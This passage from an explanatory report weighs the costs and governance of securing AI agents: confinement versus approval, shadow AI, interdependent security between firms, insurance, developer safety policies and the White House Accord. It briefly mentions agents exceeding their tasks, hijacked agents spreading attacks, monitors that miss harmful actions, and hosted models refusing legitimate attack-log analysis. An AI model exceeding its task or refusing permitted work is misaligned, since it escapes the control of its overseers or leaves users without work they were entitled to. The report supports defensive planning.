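The rule has exceptions. The model covers one threat in a single period, and it assumes that companies can buy security in small amounts with no fixed costs. A sandbox doesn't fit that assumption, because a partly built one may protect nothing. Under Gordon and Loeb's formula, a fixed cost of $40,000 on an expected loss of $400,000 would raise total spending as a share of that loss by ten percentage points.

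Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found a case that meets all of the model's assumptions and justifies spending almost 50% of the expected loss on security. When he relaxed one technical condition, the figure could approach 100%. For example, if $390,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $400,000, and smaller sums would remove only a proportional part of it, the company should spend the whole $390,000. Removing a dangerous tool from an agent can likewise eliminate a risk completely for a fixed sum.

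*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians later extended the 37% limit to many other functions. It also acknowledges that companies cannot precisely estimate the loss or its probability. The rule is most useful as a warning. If controls and lost work cost a company 90% as much as the loss it expects, as they do in the strict set-up, the company should have a specific reason for accepting that cost.

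### Losses the company could not survive

One such reason is the threat of ruin. Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral company, which considers only average losses. Such a company would see a 50% chance of losing $100,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $50 million as equally bad, because both have an expected loss of $50,000. Gordon and Loeb state that this assumption becomes unrealistic for catastrophic losses, which their model does not cover.

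If the company in the example has reserves of $3 million, a $5 million leak would bankrupt it. The yearly formula leaves out all the future profits the company would then lose. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 57% with open access, 18% with confinement and 5% with strict approval. The owners might decide to accept no more than a 1% chance of ruin in any year. Only strict approval would meet that limit, and choosing it over confinement would cost $165,000 a year.

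Reducing the size of the loss may be cheaper. Suppose the company divides its customer records into five parts and gives each agent access to only one, at a cost of $50,000 a year in upkeep and lost work. A leak would then cost $1 million. With confinement, the net value is $520,000 − $40,000 − $50,000 − $20,000, or $410,000, which is more than before, and the company would survive a leak. This works only if an attacker who takes over one agent can't use it to reach the others.

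This company, like the one with the invoice agent, needs a limit on any single loss as well as on its average yearly loss. The $5 million covers only the company's own losses, and customers whose records leak may lose more.

### Rules that employees work around

The 0.5% chance of a leak under strict approval assumes that employees follow the rules. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The drawbacks and benefits that employees experienced or expected influenced them most. People comply up to a certain point and then stop, so Beautement and colleagues suggest treating their willingness as a budget and using it where compliance matters most.

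*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that explains the idea, adds that perceived effort matters more than measured effort and accumulates across tasks. People may ignore a two-minute approval because they already have to deal with passwords, encryption and software updates. The team responsible for the approval may consider it a small burden because it doesn't see the rest of the employee's day.

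Seventeen interviews can suggest a mechanism but can't show how common it is. *Comply or die is dead* analysed interviews with 126 employees and also found that one reason people broke rules was that they saw security as conflicting with productive work. Both studies concern older technology, but an AI tool is at least as tempting as a shared password because it can save hours of work.

In the example, agents complete $300,000 less work under strict approval than under open access. Some employees will do part of the remaining work with shadow AI. If this adds 1.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak, strict approval becomes as risky as confinement, while approved agents still do $220,000 less work than they would under confinement. Clinton warns that shadow tools leave no records and generally have no off switch, so the company might not learn that its estimate was wrong.

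Over nine months, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Several organisations were reviewing work that takes days with processes designed for six-month projects. The interviews suggest that when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for sign-off, some teams stop asking and use AI without approval, so the policy ends up "pushing it underground". One executive put this shadow AI at ten times the scale of the unapproved software that companies dealt with before. AWS sells computing and AI services, so it benefits when companies approve projects faster. Executives' impressions are also weaker evidence than a count of tools.

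Other figures suggest the same thing but are also imprecise. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) gives its main finding in the title. Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026) covers a survey by the security vendor NetFoundry in which 90% of respondents were concerned about employees using unapproved AI tools. This measures concern, which could be high even where few employees use such tools.

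An organisation can use the threat of shadow AI to excuse any weak rule. A company that stores customer records where unapproved tools can't reach them can be strict about those records. If employees could paste the data into a public chatbot, the company probably needs an approved tool that is nearly as convenient. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends making the secure option the default, so that acting insecurely takes more time or effort.

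Faster reviews also help. Bradesco, a bank whose data chief AWS interviewed, sorts projects with a few questions, such as whether they use personal data and whether a person must stay involved. The answers determine each project's risk level and controls, so a harmless project doesn't have to wait behind a dangerous one. At Anthropic, compliance staff who aren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform. Clinton doesn't count this as shadow adoption, because the company can see what they built.

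### What companies report accepting

Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches, paid for a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*, 56% of organisations accept more cyber risk than they did a year ago. Of those, 47% allow AI to take actions in live systems, which is about a quarter of all the organisations in the survey.

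Accepting more risk can be sensible. If the company in the example moved from strict approval to confinement, it would quadruple its chance of a leak and gain $165,000 a year. The survey doesn't show how many of the 56% made such a calculation. Zorz's report suggests that many of them did not, because 62% of respondents agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

Most respondents also agreed that limiting an AI system's access matters more than predicting every threat. But when Illumio asked them to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do, the lowest share for any option. Instructions built into the AI ranked near the top, along with outside containment and human oversight. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara attributes the low ranking to the difficulty of deciding what a new agent should be allowed to do. He says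 companies put off setting limits until they understand the agent better, but rarely reach that point.

The company that reported this finding sells enforced limits, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Respondents could name only two controls, so some of the three-quarters who didn't name written permissions may still have them. A survey by Cequence, which also has a commercial interest, found a related gap. Although 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents the least access necessary.

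Some companies correct their decisions later, but changing an agent's access after people depend on it takes more work than setting it correctly at the start. In a survey by the security vendor Aikido, 76% of organisations had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects over the past year, according to ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects*. Among teams that release software several times a day, the figure was 98%. A restriction can be a small adjustment, so these figures don't show that most projects failed.

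### Who makes the decision

The best set-up depends on what the person choosing has to answer for. A sales director judged only on output would choose open access, which produces $600,000 of work. A security chief judged on incidents and the security budget would choose strict approval, where controls and expected losses total $85,000, compared with $140,000 for confinement. Only someone responsible for both the work and the losses has a reason to choose confinement. Gordon and Loeb say their model leaves out this conflict between senior management and the security chief.

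Nandakumara recommends that the business leader who approved the agent be accountable for the outcome, and that the security chief be responsible for the limits on its access and the means of stopping it. He notes that financial regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already expect companies to name a person accountable for what their AI does.

Many companies don't make clear who decides how much risk to accept, and the responsibility then tends to fall on the security chief. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, in which 69% worried about their own liability and 74% said their board did not clearly understand the risk. A security chief who fears personal liability but gets no credit for the agents' work has a strong incentive to be too strict.

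Clinton finds accountability clearest when an agent has its own account for one narrow job, or when it works for an employee who sits at the keyboard and answers for the result. It is least clear when an agent uses a person's access in systems that the person isn't watching. For such an agent, the company should record the owner's name, the estimates and the limits the owner accepted.

The owner also has to know how to stop the system. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, advises companies to decide in advance who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast. Clinton describes three levels of shutdown in Anthropic's office agent. Administrators can disable every connection to outside services, withdraw access from one group of users, or block only the write functions of one connection. The narrower options make it easier to act on a doubtful alarm, because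 a mistaken shutdown interrupts less work.

Security chiefs in the Trellix survey estimated that their companies take about seven hours to detect an incident involving insiders, which can include AI agents, and eight more to respond. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour could take about 15,000 in that time.

### Starting small and deciding again

Anthropic normally gives a new agent to a small group first and monitors the agent's records before expanding access. The AWS study similarly recommends starting with human approval and allowing more autonomy once the agent has proved reliable.

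A pilot can measure common problems well. If an agent exceeds its task once in 1,000 actions and takes 5,000 actions during the pilot, a company that checks the records has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one case. A pilot also shows how much useful work the agents do and how often the controls interfere with that work.

A pilot can't measure the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose it covers a tenth of the company's work for three months under open access. If the whole company's chance of a $5 million leak is 8% a year, the chance of one during the pilot is about 0.2%, so an uneventful pilot is almost no evidence that the 8% was too high. The company has to judge that risk from the blast radius and from its own test attacks on the system.

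The comparison with a new hire is also weak because a model upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight, as happened with Anthropic's incident agent, while an employee remains the same person after passing probation. The agent's earlier record is then only partial evidence about the new model. A fixed review date would miss this change, and Clinton says a list of risks reviewed every quarter can't keep up with systems that change faster. Events such as a model upgrade should prompt a new review whenever they happen.

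| Event | What the owner should reconsider |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new model | The blast radius, including every other agent it can contact |
| The agent gets a new tool, data source or right to make changes | What untrusted content it reads and what it can do |
| The agent exceeds its task, even harmlessly | The estimated chance of a serious incident |
| Records or alerts stop working | Whether the agent may continue before they are repaired |
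| The owner leaves | Who now accepts the risk |
| A pilot ends | Whether any of the agent's access should remain |

Repeating the whole assessment after every small change would use up the effort that staff are willing to put into compliance. After a model upgrade, the company could instead rerun a fixed set of test tasks and return the agent to its small group for a week. If 20 agents each get three upgrades a year and each check takes four hours, that is 240 hours of work a year, or $24,000 at $100 an hour. This is part of the cost of controls, and the checks may not be worth that cost for an agent that only summarises public web pages.

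Companies can easily forget to remove an agent's access when a pilot ends, because nobody is using the agent any more. In Cequence's survey, organisations had paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and many of those agents still had real access and credentials. An abandoned agent does no work, so even a small chance that someone misuses its credentials outweighs any benefit of leaving them active. A company can avoid most of this risk by setting an expiry date for the credentials when it approves the pilot.

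## Why company decisions leave risk with others, and what joint commitments cover

Confinement had the highest net value for the company with the customer records, but that calculation left out the harm to the people in the records. Decisions that are sound for each company can also produce a bad result overall because companies connect their systems to one another and compete for the same customers.

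### Losses that fall on outsiders

Suppose a leak costs those customers $15 million on top of the company's $5 million. The other invented figures stay the same.

| Set-up | Net value to the company | Expected loss to outsiders | Net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Confined | $380,000 | $300,000 | $80,000 |
| Strict approval | $215,000 | $75,000 | $140,000 |

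Strict approval is now the best choice. If the company stays with confinement, it gains $165,000 a year but adds $225,000 a year to the expected losses of people who had no say in the choice. The ranking changes once outsiders stand to lose more than $11 million.

Making the company pay compensation would work only if it expected to pay for at least 73% of the outsiders' losses. Even then, the threat might have little effect, because the company has only $3 million in reserves. A leak would bankrupt it anyway, and a court couldn't collect the unpaid compensation from a bankrupt company.

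A better design can remove the conflict. If the company divides its records into five parts, as in the earlier example, a leak costs $4 million in total. Confinement is then worth $410,000 to the company and $350,000 to everyone combined, more than strict approval in both cases. Nobody has to force the company to make this change, because it earns $30,000 more by doing so.

### Partners whose systems connect

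An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still load a bomb that arrives from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag from Malta that reached the plane through Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or Heathrow. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, used this case to ask whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves when their safety also depends on others. A company whose agent takes messages from a supplier's agent is in a similar position, because someone who hijacks the supplier's agent can use it to attack the company.

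In the numerical example, an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of causing itself a loss of 1,000. It also has a 10% chance of passing such a loss to its partner. Protection costs 185 and removes the risk a firm creates, but not the risk from its partner. The table gives the expected cost to firm A, then to firm B.

| | B protects itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects itself** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
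| **A does not** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

A saves 15 by protecting itself if B does too. If B doesn't, A pays 285 with protection and 280 without. Both firms may therefore stay unprotected and pay 280 each, although they would pay only 185 each if both protected themselves. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone.

Let p be the chance of a self-inflicted loss, q the chance of one caused by the partner, and L the size of the loss. Protection is worth pL, or 200, to a firm whose partner is protected. If the partner is unprotected, it is worth only pL(1 − q), or 180, because one time in ten the partner causes the loss anyway. When protection costs between 180 and 200, there are two stable outcomes: both firms protect themselves, or neither does.

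This result depends on the assumption that a second breach does no extra damage. That is reasonable for a leak of bank details, but less so for thefts from a payment account, because a thief can take money twice. If the damage from every breach added up in full, protection would be worth 200 whatever the partner did, and firms would have no reason to wait for each other.

The problem can get much worse as more firms connect. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so protection is still worth about 181 to each of ten airlines when none of the others has it. A computer virus can spread to every machine on a network. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks, protection is worth about 77 to a firm in a network of ten if all the others are unprotected, and only about 1 in a network of fifty. AI agents are probably closer to computers than to planes, since one compromised software package or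 hijacked agent can send the same text to many other agents.

The process also works in reverse. Suppose protection costs 150 in the network of ten. A firm will buy it if at most two of the others are exposed, so once seven firms have protected themselves, the remaining three will follow. A few large customers could start this process by refusing connections from unprotected suppliers. Kunreuther and Heal similarly suggest that members of the airlines' trade association could refuse transferred bags from any airline that doesn't screen them.

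If protection costs 185, a credible assurance that the other firm will protect itself solves the problem. If it costs 250, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still be better off with protection than at 280 each without it, but either can cut its own cost to 200 by dropping out while the other pays. An agreement at that price needs a penalty, and the fine would have to exceed 70 to make protection the cheaper choice whatever the other firm did.

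### Competition between careful and careless firms

Competition can create the same dilemma even between firms whose systems never connect. Suppose two AI developers would each earn $100 million a year. Stricter security costs a developer $20 million in delays. Each careless developer causes incidents that cost both of them $15 million in lost trust. If only one of them is careful, $30 million of business moves to its faster rival. (All these figures are invented.)

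Each developer earns $80 million if both are careful and $70 million if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns $35 million and the careless one earns $115 million. Each developer therefore earns more by being careless, whatever the other does.

The result reverses if customers prefer the careful developer. That developer would need to attract only a little over $5 million of business from a careless rival for caution to pay in every case. Much of the disagreement about whether the industry needs shared rules is about whether business would move to the careful developer or to the careless one.

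### Whether customers, courts and insurers reward security

After six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that "they're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The general argument is that companies with poor security lose customers, pay damages and face higher insurance premiums, so self-interest will make them careful.

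Customers reward some kinds of security. A bank has good reason to prefer a provider that protects the bank's own data. But it gains nothing directly from a filter that stops the provider's other users from making weapons, and the filter wrongly blocks some of the bank's own requests. When Anthropic began retaining prompts, OpenAI kept offering zero retention. When hosted models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model. In both cases, the pressure was against a control that mainly protects outsiders. Investors, however, did not punish Anthropic for delaying its next model.

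Courts could correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. In the two-firm example, a firm liable for its partner's losses would buy protection at any price below 300, because protection saves the firm 200 and its partner 100. But someone has to prove where the loss started, and Kunreuther and Heal point out that this took many months of forensic work after Lockerbie. It may be just as hard with agents, since a hijacked agent's actions can look legitimate in the logs.

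The Hugging Face attack is an easier case because OpenAI has published an account of what its agents did. A legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the attack in September, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The lawsuit shows that developers face some legal risk, but it does not yet show that courts will make them pay.

Insurance could put a price on risk before anything goes wrong. If the company with the customer records had to insure the full $20 million at a fair premium, it would pay $400,000 a year under confinement and $100,000 under strict approval. Its own calculation would then match the calculation for everyone affected.

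Ordinary insurance does this imperfectly. An insurer usually pays its client's losses whoever caused them, so it has little reason to reward a client for protecting others. In the two-firm example, an insurer would take at most 180 off a protected client's premium if the other firm were unprotected. Kunreuther and Heal note that a single insurer covering both firms could require both to protect themselves and take off the full 200.

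In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI losses, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from a fault in one provider's model.

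An insurance exclusion applies to careful and careless clients alike, so it doesn't reward security. It does leave the loss with the company, which gives a solvent company more reason to prevent it. If the company can't pay, outsiders bear the loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, instead combines cover for AI agents with an audit against its own security standard. If such policies became common, insurers could start to charge lower premiums for better controls, but they would first need enough claims to know which controls work.

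### Developers whose safeguards depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that approach because of what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

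The policy now lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommended standard on its own. Its plans and recommendations differ more for models that could double the pace of AI progress. It recommends that developers of these models make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not cause catastrophe by misusing or stealing them, which would probably require security close to RAND's SL4. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its safeguards and publish reports on the risks. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

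Anthropic also recognises that shared rules could make security cheaper. Developers bound by credible shared rules would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights, though they would still have to defend against everyone else.

An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) also let safeguards depend on what rivals do.

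| Developer | Situation | What the developer may or will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| Anthropic | A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
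| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own requirements, if this adds no meaningful risk, it announces the change and it remains more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt its own |

OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, so outsiders would at least know when OpenAI had used it. DeepMind's clause is less specific. DeepMind justifies it by saying that its safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

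Anthropic's appendix has no row for a close rival with weaker safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this situation is the most likely and presumes that Anthropic would proceed. He also objects that Anthropic judges the strength of its own safety argument and can change the policy at any time. The earlier safety levels, with their lists of required controls, were useful to outsiders because they constrained the company. Without them, he argues, the policy depends on trust, and people who trust Anthropic to judge its own case may not trust its competitors to judge theirs.

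The clauses have the same problem as what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models already pose. Suppose five developers each sell a model that could help an attacker commit the same crime, and the attacker needs only one. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though the five together create the entire risk.

Anthropic has tried to limit this reasoning. It must acknowledge significant absolute risk in its published risk reports, even when the marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic (2026) later gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. The company also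 clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate.

The policy is easiest to defend when a pause would only send customers to a less careful rival. The evidence from 2026 on whether that would happen is mixed. OpenAI did not follow Anthropic on data retention. But after Amodei called for slower development in September, OpenAI's chief executive agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Nautilus reports. OpenAI also paused some of its training that year, and Anthropic delayed a model in November without waiting for a law or a common rule. Rivals therefore don't always exploit each other's caution, which weakens the case for assuming that they will. But a policy that permits a pause but doesn't require one gives rivals and other outsiders little idea of when one will happen.

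Thezvi concedes that a government that could veto any model might use that power for other ends. Anthropic itself thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for their safety and whether those arguments were adequate.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

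- Controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and ensures that problems get fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

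The first layer comes closest to a limit on risk, because the companies want to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Read literally, that would allow no incidents. But the Accord has no measure of success and no penalty for failure. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. They also have no common auditor or testing method.

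A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, makes a similar criticism in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody could enforce that wording. The negotiator found the word "will" used only about regular meetings on standards. The criticism is a little harsh, since the Accord also states that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the negotiator is right that the signers' commercial incentives haven't changed. If the companies face the dilemma described above, a promise with no penalty for breaking it won't be enough to make them follow through.

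The Accord could be more useful where companies mainly need assurance about one another's controls. If an outside auditor confirmed that five signers had good controls, the sixth could invest in its own with less fear of falling behind. But the companies would need to see one another's results, and the Accord's reports go to each company's own board.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the signers agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. With these dates, people can tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but not how much risk it still accepts.

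### Shared warnings and compulsory audits

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities under an agreement announced in March 2025. If one developer discovers a new way around a misuse filter, the others can fix their own filters before attackers try it. This sharing is a small burden on a company and also protects its rivals, so it can work without much enforcement. The agreement doesn't oblige members to act on a warning or delay a model.

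Illinois's SB 315 makes safety audits a legal duty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the audits as part of a wave of state laws that also require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents. A legal duty makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because a developer can't save money by skipping the audit while its rivals pay for theirs.

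| Commitment | Is it compulsory? | What it requires | Does it fix an amount of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Controls, an internal team, outside audits and board oversight | No, only a process |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Only by agreement among members | Sharing information about flaws, threats and capabilities | No, only a process |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Safety audits | No, an audit duty is a process |

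An audit can confirm that a company meets a standard, but someone still has to choose the standard. Suppose one developer requires its monitor to catch 95% of harmful actions and another requires 60%. An auditor finds that the monitors catch 96% and 61%, so both developers pass, even though the second monitor misses 39% of harmful actions and the first misses 4%. The audit would still expose a developer that claimed 95% but achieved 61%.

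These arrangements also cover only some of the organisations that create the risk. Crowell & Moring note that the Accord's text refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and that far more companies deploy models than train them. Only six companies have signed. A company that gives a purchased agent access to its customer records has made no commitment under the Accord, nor has a developer of open-weight models that has not signed it.

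Companies that choose a common limit in private meetings would also take on legal risk. Crowell & Moring warn that the signers' plan to set standards together may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A limit set by law would avoid much of that risk and would bind companies that never signed. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, but the provisions that Crowell & Moring describe, on risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, also mostly prescribe processes rather than a limit.

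## How an industry could set a shared level of acceptable risk

Regulators of workplaces, aircraft and card payments have published numerical limits on acceptable risk. AI has no such limits yet, though in November 2026 senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed ways to restrict what developers may build.

### Three limits with numbers

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published criteria that sort risks by an individual's yearly chance of death.

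| Band | Yearly chance of death | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing beyond ordinary precautions |

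The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public, who have the risk imposed on them. The HSE first published figures of this kind for nuclear power stations in 1988, after the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended it.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English court interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that a firm can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. That is stricter than the Gordon and Loeb rule, under which a company stops spending once the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss. The duty also covers people outside the firm. For the company with the customer records, moving from confinement to strict approval would cost $240,000 a year and prevent $300,000 of expected losses, $225,000 of them borne by outsiders. If the duty applied, the company would have to make the move, or find a cheaper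 way to get the same protection, even though it would avoid only $75,000 of losses itself.

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe require that any failure condition that could destroy a large aircraft be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They started from the accident record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them due to failures of the aircraft's systems. This gave a target of one in ten million per flight hour for all such failures on an aircraft combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. A separate rule requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

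Europe's payment rules use measured losses instead of predicted ones. A customer who pays online must normally prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a phone. A 2018 regulation lets a payment firm skip this step for transactions that look low-risk, as long as its fraud rate stays below a fixed level. The rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type.

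| Largest payment without the extra check | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A firm that exceeds its limit has to tell the regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it loses the exemption for that band until it has a quarter at or below the limit. An auditor reviews the method and the reported rates every year. If the customer's bank skips the check and the payment is fraudulent, the customer doesn't bear the loss unless they took part in the fraud.

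The European Banking Authority drafted these rules and the European Commission adopted them. The first draft had no such exemption. The authority added it after a public consultation drew 224 responses, many from firms worried that compulsory checks would reduce their sales. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the underlying law, so the figures may change when new technical rules follow.

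### What these fields have and AI lacks

Each of these limits depends on failure data. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing directly that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would therefore take about three billion hours of operation without a failure.

Aircraft engineers avoid this by combining components whose failure rates they can measure. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. AI controls are harder to combine this way. Anthropic's testers did worse than usual on the commands that the automatic reviewer had missed, so the two controls weren't independent.

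Aviation authorities require more rigorous development and testing for software whose faults would have worse effects, rather than assigning the software a failure probability. This approach is hard to apply to language models because much of that rigour consists of tracing each part of the code back to a written requirement, and nobody can do that with a model's weights.

A certified aircraft part also stays the same until somebody changes it through a controlled process. AI models change every few months, and an upgrade alone can change what an agent does, as it did with Anthropic's incident agent. As a result, a year of failure data may not apply to the current product.

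The older fields also have regulators with the power to stop an activity. The United States had no regulator with a clear procedure for this when the government became worried about Fable 5 in June 2026, so it used export controls. Executives and researchers quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said that using export controls for a model safety concern could create uncertainty about releasing frontier AI. Security experts also said that the type of flaw involved would take weeks to fix and that new ones could still emerge. Companies can plan for a limit only if they know about it before the government enforces it.

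### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit for AI. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. A capability threshold sets what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended systems on its own.

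The risk threshold addresses what people care about but is much harder to apply. In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each have a 0.10% chance per year of carrying out an attack that costs over $1 billion, and a new model would raise this to 0.12%. The chance of at least one such attack in a year would rise from 4.9% to 5.8%. A limit of 0.1 percentage points on that increase would forbid the model, but the decision would depend on a change of 0.02 points in each group's chance, which no test could detect.

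Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds, and that risk thresholds should matter more if risk estimates become more reliable.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) follows a similar approach. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may add risk estimates. It must then explain why the risk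 in each tier would be acceptable, leave a safety margin for testing errors and for safeguards that work less well than expected, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable.

The code requires a margin but doesn't fix its size. Anthropic had already used such a margin in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Assuming that a model needs protections unless tests rule it out is a simple margin that requires no probability, but it becomes more burdensome as tests become less conclusive.

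xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, used figures in its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). It would release a model if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. Outsiders can test that, which is a real advantage over a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. But it is a limit on test scores and says little about the risk that remains, because a persistent user can keep rewording a question until one version gets an answer.

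Developers can also treat these documents as paperwork. The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Meta declined to sign the EU code.

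### If the probabilities are invented

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody knows the probabilities. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate, and two careful teams could disagree by a factor of 100. A precise limit may then only encourage companies to adjust their estimates until they meet it. For example, if the limit is one in 10,000, a company whose first estimate is one in 3,000 might revise its assumptions to get a lower number.

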